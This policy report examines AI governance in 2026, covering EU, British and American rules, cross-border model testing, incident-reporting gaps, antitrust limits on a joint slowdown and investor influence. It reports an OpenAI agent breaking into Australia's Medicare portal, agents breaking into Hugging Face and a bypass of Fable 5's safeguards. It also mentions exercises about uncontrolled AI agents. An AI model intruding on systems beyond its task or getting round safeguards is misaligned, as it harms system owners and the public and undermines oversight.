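The national half of the system is further behind. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices will follow in August 2028. As of December 2026, national authorities have much less to enforce than they would have had under the Act's original timetable, and the AI Office has held its main powers for only four months.

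### A British forum with no powers of its own

Britain has no general AI law, so its existing regulators apply their own laws to AI. The competition, data protection and communications regulators founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the financial regulator joined the following year. The forum has a small staff and an annual work plan, but it can't order a company to do anything or overrule a member.

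Such regulators can have conflicting goals. When Google planned to block the cookies that advertisers use to follow people around the web, the change could have improved privacy but also made advertisers more dependent on Google. The competition and data protection authorities reviewed the plan together, and in 2022 Google made legally binding promises about how it would proceed. Google later dropped the plan, so the compromise was never fully tested. The two authorities might have cooperated without a forum, although regular meetings probably made it easier.

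In a one-year trial that began in April 2024, the forum also gave free, informal answers to companies whose questions concerned at least two of its members. This helps firms that would otherwise get separate and perhaps contradictory advice. However, coordination doesn't give the four members new powers, and no British regulator can block the release of a frontier model because it is dangerous.

### American states and the federal government

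Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, and several states have acted instead. California's SB 53, the law on safety frameworks, also requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 sets a 72-hour deadline.

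Companies complain that they could have to follow fifty sets of rules. Some Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year block on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband money. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

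The dispute only partly follows party lines. Bracy notes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called federal efforts to override state AI rules bad policy. States can also test a rule that Congress might later copy. SB 53 lets California accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, but no such rule exists yet. For now, the clearest legal duty to report a frontier AI incident in the United States is to a state office with no responsibility for foreign affairs.

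### Testing the same models in different countries

Regulators could avoid repeating each other's work if they trusted each other's tests, much as aviation authorities rely on foreign certificates. The main attempt to build that trust is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. It launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Britain now coordinates it.

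The network's early exercises mostly examined the testing methods rather than whether a particular model was safe.

| Exercise | Design | Differences it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented facts and multilingual ability | Small differences in method, and in how each team had optimised the model to run, could change the scores |
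| Results published in June 2025 | Teams tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, for harms such as privacy violations and help with crime | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and automated graders did not always agree with human ones |
| July 2025 | Teams tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber capabilities | Choices such as how many attempts an agent got could affect the results, and graders had to read its whole record of work, not just its final answer |

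Because of these findings, if a British team finds a model dangerous and a Japanese team doesn't, they can check, before arguing about policy, whether one team gave the model more attempts. The exercises also showed why a company shouldn't assume that a model that passes safety tests in English is safe in Kenya.

The network has no right to demand a model, and its first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download. We can learn little from those exercises about whether ten governments could agree, within days, on what to do about a new commercial system that only one of them has tested. The incidents of 2026 raised that problem and the simpler one of whether anyone would tell the other governments at all.

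### The breach of the Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June, OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent, which had been asked to research medical spending, broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data.

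OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of past agent runs and had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The email described a vulnerability that one of OpenAI's models had used, and offered a briefing. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon, a Friday. Staff began checking the report on Monday and confirmed the problem on Tuesday.

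The news took nine days from the email to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Officials then worried that OpenAI might go public before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Albanese had complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure and that the incident might have affected three other government systems. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Albanese said investigators did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information.

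Australia's central offices learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record what its agent had done, and at least 29 more to tell Services Australia. The other nine days passed inside the Australian government. A rule requiring companies to report within a day of discovery would have saved about four weeks. Most of the remaining delay could have been avoided only if OpenAI had monitored its agents more closely in June.

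No law is known to have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Australian data-breach law requires the organisation that holds the personal information to notify, and here that was the victim. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably didn't cover this one, and any report would still have gone to California. Even if the portal had been in Germany, the European rules might not have helped. Reports under those rules go to the AI Office rather than to the owner of the damaged system, and it is doubtful how far the rules apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

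Australia was able to set up a taskforce and order a rapid review, and its government now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it plans for 2027. But a national law may be hard to apply to a company that runs the agent in another country and is the only party that knows there is something to report.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the export-control case, information moved within days, but only between American parties. Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Bracy, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about the flaw that its researchers had found in Fable's safeguards. Amazon had no known duty to report it. Several senior officials, including the Treasury and commerce secretaries, then held tense calls with Anthropic.

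The two sides disagree about those calls. In the government's version, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic said that the flaw was minor and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and, according to Anthropic, did not explain the security concern in detail. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, a ban on foreign nationals shut out Americans too.

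It is still unclear whether the department had the authority to do this. The government did not publish its legal basis, and such letters are normally secret, according to Just Security. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on rules that let it impose an export licence on a single company immediately, without public consultation. Those rules fit chip sales better than remote use of a model, because when someone in Paris sends a question to a server in America, the model never leaves the country. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law was enough. Anthropic negotiated rather than sued, so its case produced no court ruling.

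Foreign governments had even less say. Public accounts mention no warning to any of them before the order. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of talks, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order did not exempt the institute. Al Carns, a British MP, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been studying or trying out a model that a foreign government then switched off. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over losing access.

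On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned the next day with an extra filter. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models, quick warnings about ways around their safeguards, and computing power for tests. It made no such promises to other governments, though it said it was working to restore access for foreign partners.

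Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond what other tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

In June, Anthropic and the government could still have scored the same bypass differently. Anthropic would have scored it low on the first criterion, while the government's supporters spoke of a cyber weapon. A government tester's score would also carry more weight abroad than one from the company selling the model.

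Four months later, in October, the administration had still not released its framework for reviewing models, and it was unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If it does, an institute in Singapore or Kenya could lose the chance to test a model before people in that country start using it.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

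Secrecy was better justified in the third case. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The statement mentions no other government and withholds the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check how promptly the companies reported them.

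The public learned of the weaknesses in stages. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks the same day to speed up their move to newer encryption. People could reasonably find the two messages hard to reconcile.

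Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, but he referred questions about who had made it to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

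Claessens (2026), in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*, reported on 4 December that the European Commission said it shared the American concerns, and that German authorities had considered shortening their own timetable for replacing old encryption. It is unclear whether either had received the same details as Britain. Banks in Nairobi and Lima use much of the same cryptography, but their governments had to work from press releases. By the end of the week, conflicting warnings had unsettled markets, and US officials and the companies were coordinating their statements to calm people, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.

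It was also unclear who should speak for the US government. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets civilian cryptographic standards but made no statement until the day after the NSA's announcement. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that NIST should have taken the lead. The NSA protects government networks but also spies on foreign ones, so people abroad may suspect it of keeping a useful weakness to itself. In an update on 7 December, Soghoian cited a Reuters report that the NSA had already halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and was proposing rules for resuming it.

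Telling every government at once would have been reckless, because a leak could have given attackers a head start. Security researchers commonly limit this risk by warning the people who must fix a flaw and agreeing on a publication date. Who should decide whom to warn remains an open question. In this case two companies and one government decided, and neither the EU nor Kenya's government is known to have had a way to ask to be included.

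### Notification, authority and access

| | Medicare portal | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew first | OpenAI, by 12 August | Amazon's researchers | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| First known warning to a government | To Australia, 10 September | To the US, by 12 June | To the US, on an undisclosed date |
| Known duty to warn other governments | None | None | None |
| Who controlled the next step | OpenAI, then Australian agencies | The US Commerce Department | The companies and US agencies |
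| Who depended on them | Australia | Users and testers abroad | Most other governments |

A duty to notify would have made the most difference in Australia, where nobody had a good reason for waiting. It would have made little difference with Fable, because allied governments learned of the order almost immediately but had no influence over it. A badly written duty could have done harm in cryptography by requiring wide disclosure before anyone could replace the weak systems.

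Authority was unclear in a different way each time. OpenAI used a public tip line, perhaps because no particular Australian office was responsible for taking reports from an AI company whose agent had broken into a government system. The Commerce Department acted quickly under a law that may not fit the case. In the cryptography case, the agency with the most secret information spoke before the agency responsible for civilian standards did.

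Size only partly explains why smaller states did badly. The EU is one of the world's largest markets and still lost access to Mythos overnight. Britain heard about the cryptographic weaknesses because of its long-standing intelligence partnership with the United States, not its membership in a network of AI testers. Australia has a similar partnership and belongs to the same network, but neither helped while OpenAI had not told anyone.

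Three cases can't establish how often such failures happen. All three became public because something had gone wrong or might go wrong, while a quick private warning that worked might leave no record. All three involve American companies, and a Chinese developer might behave better or worse. None includes a comparison with a similar company that had a legal duty to warn a foreign government, so the claim that a duty would have helped is an inference from the dates. Much of the evidence about Fable and the cryptographic weaknesses comes from the companies and officials whose conduct is in question.

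Governments have solved a similar problem before. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, other countries learned of it only when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention that requires a country to notify others without delay if an accident could send significant radiation across their borders. It took effect that October. The convention covers both public and private facilities. It doesn't restrict what anyone may build, which helps explain why countries on both sides of the cold war accepted it so quickly.

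An AI version of the treaty would first need a US law requiring companies to report incidents to the government. The Soviet government ran its own reactors and knew about the explosion, but the US government may not know what an agent inside OpenAI has done, and it can't warn Australia about an incident it hasn't heard of. The treaty would also need to name an office in each country that checks its messages every day, including weekends.

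## How competition and investors affect coordination between AI companies

Requiring AI companies to report incidents would not limit how fast they work. Several of their leaders now think the whole field should slow down, but each company has strong reasons not to do so alone, and competition law limits what rivals can agree on. Investors can push a company to speed up or slow down, though so far they have mostly funded faster development.

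### Why a cautious company keeps going

Any developer could repeat Anthropic's argument that stopping alone would leave AI to less careful rivals. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points out that each developer may believe it is more careful than the others and so conclude that it should continue. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling on all developers to pause large training runs for six months, but none did.

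Companies sometimes accept shorter delays. OpenAI paused some of its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. How much longer a company could wait depends partly on the expenses it has to cover.

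Anthropic's finances became public when it prepared to sell shares. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

If a delay cost Anthropic 10% of that quarter's revenue (an invented figure) and saved nothing, the company would lose another $1.7 billion. That is three times its actual operating loss and would bring the total loss to about $2.3 billion. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, so it could survive that. Its spending commitments are a bigger problem, because they equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it can pay them only if it keeps growing. The true cost of a delay would be higher if customers switched to a rival permanently,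 and lower if rivals had to wait too.

### From a staff letter to a proposed speed limit

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might progress faster than people could understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By early August it had 1,324 signatures, according to the software developer Willison. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

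The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they signed as individuals, so the letter didn't commit any company to anything. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague.

Amodei was more direct on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of agents could behave. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet. The essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators whatever its rivals did.

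Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to block risky training. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states might get ahead and that the world would lose AI's benefits.

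Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has for now imposed a wait of only 14 days on itself. The difference roughly indicates how much more restraint the company would accept if its rivals were under the same rule.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. There are grounds for suspicion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first proposed slowing it, and that the company was about to sell shares. A large company can also afford evaluators and audits more easily than a new competitor.

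But some parts of the plan would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes carelessly. The waiting period would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model. Sacks's charge is about motive, and a rule that benefits Anthropic could still make AI development safer.

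Amodei wants Anthropic to lead the market and use that position to raise everyone's safety standards. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's standards are inadequate and that its lead pushes competitors to move faster. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody has settled what pacing would involve, which makes pacing easy to support but hard to evaluate.

### What rivals may agree on

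Section 1 of America's Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. A joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output. The table combines Felstead's analysis of pauses with other established parts of American law.

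| What the companies do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly ask the government for rules | Low | Courts protect petitions to government |
| Slow down separately, under public pressure | Low | There is no agreement |
| Do safety research together | Usually low | A federal statute requires courts to weigh the benefits, and partners who notify the government face smaller damages |
| Each hire the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Uncertain | One company's failed test stops another company's work |
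| Sign an agreement to stop training or releasing models | High | A court may treat it as a limit on output |
| Obey a law that orders them all to stop | Low | Complying with a law is not a conspiracy |

The measures that would make a pause credible would also increase the legal risk. A written commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for leaving would all be evidence of an agreement.

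A safety motive might not be a defence under antitrust law either. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected that defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

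European law leaves more room for such arguments. In 2000 the European Commission let manufacturers of most of Europe's washing machines agree to stop selling the least efficient ones, because buyers and the environment would benefit. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A joint limit on AI training would be meant to protect the public, like the washing-machine agreement, but it would hold back the best products, like the carmakers' agreement.

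On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in the US, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down AI progress. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written in an essay that some safety conversations would need a government waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They may struggle to prove their case, because the companies could agree in public that slower progress would be wise without agreeing on how much to slow down. But the suit shows executives that even discussing a slowdown can lead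 to legal costs.

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both stricter rules and an exemption from existing ones, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, partly because industries have long used safety as an excuse to restrict competition. But many wanted clearer guidance.

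Companies currently have little official guidance on cooperating with competitors. The competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines in late 2024 without replacing them, according to CEI, a free-market research group. The agencies began considering new guidelines in February 2026. The uncertainty affects even routine cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a report that members of the Frontier Model Forum weren't sure what they could lawfully tell one another about attempts to copy their models.

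New guidelines could make it safer to share test results or warnings. A long, enforceable pause would probably need legislation, which could also cover developers that refused to join a private agreement.

### Funding terms and board seats

Investors have the most bargaining power before they invest. When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not adopt a more conventional corporate structure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change that October. The deal is unusually clear evidence that a funding term can influence how a developer governs itself, although OpenAI had already wanted to restructure.

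The attorneys general of California and Delaware, not investors, added safety conditions by using their legal power over OpenAI's non-profit parent. Under these conditions, a safety committee can stop the release of a model, and directors must consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' profits, when dealing with safety and security.

Some investments reward speed directly. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia said they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. An investor could instead release money in stages as a developer passed independent safety tests, but there is no well-known example of a large AI funding round on those terms.

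A board seat gives an investor a formal say in a company's decisions, but a large investor may have influence without one. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, which had no seat, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, partly out of loyalty and partly because a planned share sale was at risk. Altman returned within five days. Microsoft then obtained a non-voting seat, but gave it up in 2024 while competition authorities were examining its relationship with OpenAI. American law generally bars the same person from sitting on the boards of two large competitors, so an investor with stakes in several developers usually can't coordinate them by appointing the same director to each.

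### Shareholder votes and Anthropic's founders

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no control. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold its stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held by a company that the seven co-founders own carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders could therefore defeat a safety proposal that every other shareholder supported, or a proposal for less caution.

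The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing their vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it. This structure protects cautious decisions from impatient shareholders as long as the founders and trustees want to be cautious, but the company must still pay its suppliers.

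Anthropic's shareholders have one other legal option because the company is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law lets shareholders who together hold at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. But courts give wide discretion to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest, so these suits would be hard to win.

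At other companies, proposals on AI have attracted a lot of support without passing.

| Company and date | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Netflix, June 2024 | A similar report | 43.3% |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on AI-generated misinformation | About 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on AI-generated misinformation | About 18% |
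| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on the sources of its AI training data | About 36% |

Support was low at Meta and Alphabet partly because of who controls the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, so 17% support is more than two-fifths of the votes he doesn't control. All five proposals were requests for information, and none would have delayed a model. In November 2025 the US securities regulator stopped reviewing most companies' reasons for excluding shareholder proposals that season, which made proposals easier to leave off the ballot.

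Investors can also act together without a shareholder vote. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies, coordinates dozens of investment firms that urge technology companies to publish ethical principles for AI. The share of 200 large technology companies that had done so rose from about a fifth in 2023 to about a quarter in 2024. Some would have published principles anyway, and publishing them may not change how a company trains its models.

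### Disclosure, insurance and lobbying

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose the risks and commitments that matter to investors, which is why outsiders can now see Anthropic's $895 billion. Regulators can also punish false statements. In 2024 two American investment advisers paid a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. But because securities law only protects investors from being misled, a company can keep taking a catastrophic risk as long as it describes the risk accurately.

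The documents also leave out much that matters for coordination. A filing can show how much a company owes its suppliers, but not how long its directors would delay a model or how a supplier would respond to a delay. Investors may get promises in private, and a fund's voting record doesn't show what its managers told the chief executive in conversation. The record also doesn't show whether a fund voted against a safety report because it thought the risk was small or because it thought the report would be useless.

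Insurers could charge careless AI developers more or refuse to cover them, as they do with buildings that lack sprinklers. So far they have mostly tried to avoid the risk. In January 2026, a company that drafts standard policies for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, though one source put the amount much lower. Both amounts are far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears. Insurers have few past claims from which to calculate a price, and one disaster could produce thousands of claims at once.

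Lobbying may be the route with the largest effect, because it shapes the rules for every developer. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in OpenAI and several other developers, campaigned against a strict California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then became major donors to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI and raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. After the November elections, the newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly despite their spending, and that pro-safety groups had done well.

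### Can investors discipline a reckless company?

Some people expect investors to restrain careless developers because accidents are expensive. Markets react quickly to failures. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in value in one day in February 2023, after its chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement. Shareholders can also replace directors. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three board seats because large funds supported it. Those funds own part of nearly every big company, so a disaster that damaged the whole economy would cost them far more than they could make from one AI developer.

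Caution doesn't always hurt a company's share price. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period and training delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and buyers may have liked the prospect of a law that would restrain Anthropic's rivals.

Alphabet's share price fell when its product looked worse than its competitor's, which is a reason to work faster. ExxonMobil had no founder with a majority of the votes, so its shareholders could outvote management. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while a catastrophe would mostly harm other people, so investors can find a gamble attractive even when it is terrible for everyone else. Banks cut off countries on the FATF's lists because regulators could fine the banks themselves, but no regulator fines a fund for backing a careless AI developer.

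### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Climate policy provides the best recent test of whether financial companies can jointly restrain an industry. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with UN support. They promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set targets for 2030. Membership grew to more than 140 banks. A bank that acted alone in refusing to lend to a coal company would lose the customer to another bank, and joint commitments seemed to solve this problem.

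American politicians soon attacked the alliance as a cartel. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks. Some of those banks had already threatened to leave because they feared lawsuits. That same month, the wider coalition the alliance belonged to dropped a link to stricter UN criteria. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump's re-election, and the other five had followed by early January. Large Canadian and Japanese banks left over the next few months. In April 2025 the remaining members loosened the requirement to aim for 1.5°C of warming, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer, and the alliance closed in October.

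No court had found it illegal, but the threat of litigation and the change of government were enough to make members leave, because they faced no penalty for leaving and gained little by being the last to stay. Weakening the promise did not stop the departures.

The alliance may not have achieved much even while it was growing. *Business as Usual* (Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, 2024) compared lending by members and non-members in the euro area. Members had not cut lending to the industries they had promised to clean up any more than non-members had. The paper also found no evidence that members had persuaded their borrowers to set climate targets.

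Investors who agreed to finance only AI developers that accepted a limit on the speed of development would face similar attacks. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the world's largest fund managers, claiming that the firms had used their shareholdings to reduce coal production. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in August 2025. AI developers have far fewer large funders than coal and oil companies have banks, so an agreement would be easier to negotiate. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia own stakes in AI developers and also sell them chips or computing power, so a slowdown would reduce both the value of their stakes and their sales.

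## What surveys, interviews and exercises say about working across technology, policy and finance

Researchers have surveyed and interviewed investors, officials and developers, and put some of them through simulated crises. These studies help show how well the three groups understand one another, which is hard to judge from funding terms and share prices. Most of the samples are small, and many respondents volunteered, so the percentages are rough estimates.

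### What experts want and what they expect

Experts largely agree on what AI companies should do. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices. Almost all (98%) agreed that developers of very advanced AI should assess the risks before release and let outsiders audit their models.

Experts are much less hopeful about governments. In spring 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked foreign-policy experts where AI governance will be in 2035, on a scale from each major country running its own competing system to all of them following common, enforced rules (100). *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses. The median was 29, and more than 80% of respondents answered below 50. The most common view was that a binding multilateral agreement would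 most likely start with a US-China deal.

CFR recruited respondents by email among its own members and partner institutes. Of the respondents who described themselves, 84% were based in North America, 41% were 65 or older, and only 39% said they knew the technical side of AI well. Respondents were forecasting, so a low score doesn't mean they opposed common rules. They answered before the United States and China announced their incident channel.

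*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six layers of checks for verifying such a deal, ranging from security features built into chips to protection for whistleblowers. It concludes that the layers could eventually back each other up, but much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined cheat.

More than 70% of CFR's respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal call an accident the most likely trigger for change, but respondents were asked only what effect an accident would have if it happened. They gave much the same answer about a binding treaty. Chatham House (2026) also argues that coordination is close to impossible at present and that states and companies should prepare to act together after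 a crisis.

### Rehearsing a crisis

Role-playing exercises give some idea of how that might go. In the game Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018, players run the American and Chinese governments and AI companies as they compete to build transformative AI. After running 43 games between 2020 and 2024, facilitators reported that racing was destabilising, and that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last.

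More recent exercises at RAND take about two hours and focus on a single emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers during a huge cyberattack. A second paper, also titled *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), describes one about a pandemic. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers.

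| Exercise | Runs and players | Scenario | What recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, 2025 | 4 runs, in a format for 10–16 players | The attack turns out to come from AI agents that nobody controls | Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed |
| Viral Uplift, 2026 | 10 runs, 119 players in all | A virus designed with AI escapes, and others race to make similar weapons | Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or go after dangerous groups |
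| European exercises, 2026 | 3 runs, 15–20 officials each | Criminals exploit a model whose developer the state has funded | Officials argued over whether this was a national crisis and depended on the developer for information |

In the European exercises, a rival then released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so putting pressure on the original developer no longer solved the problem. The officials wanted help from other countries, but negotiations were too slow to be useful during the crisis. An accident might make governments willing to sign an agreement, but they would need to have drafted most of it beforehand.

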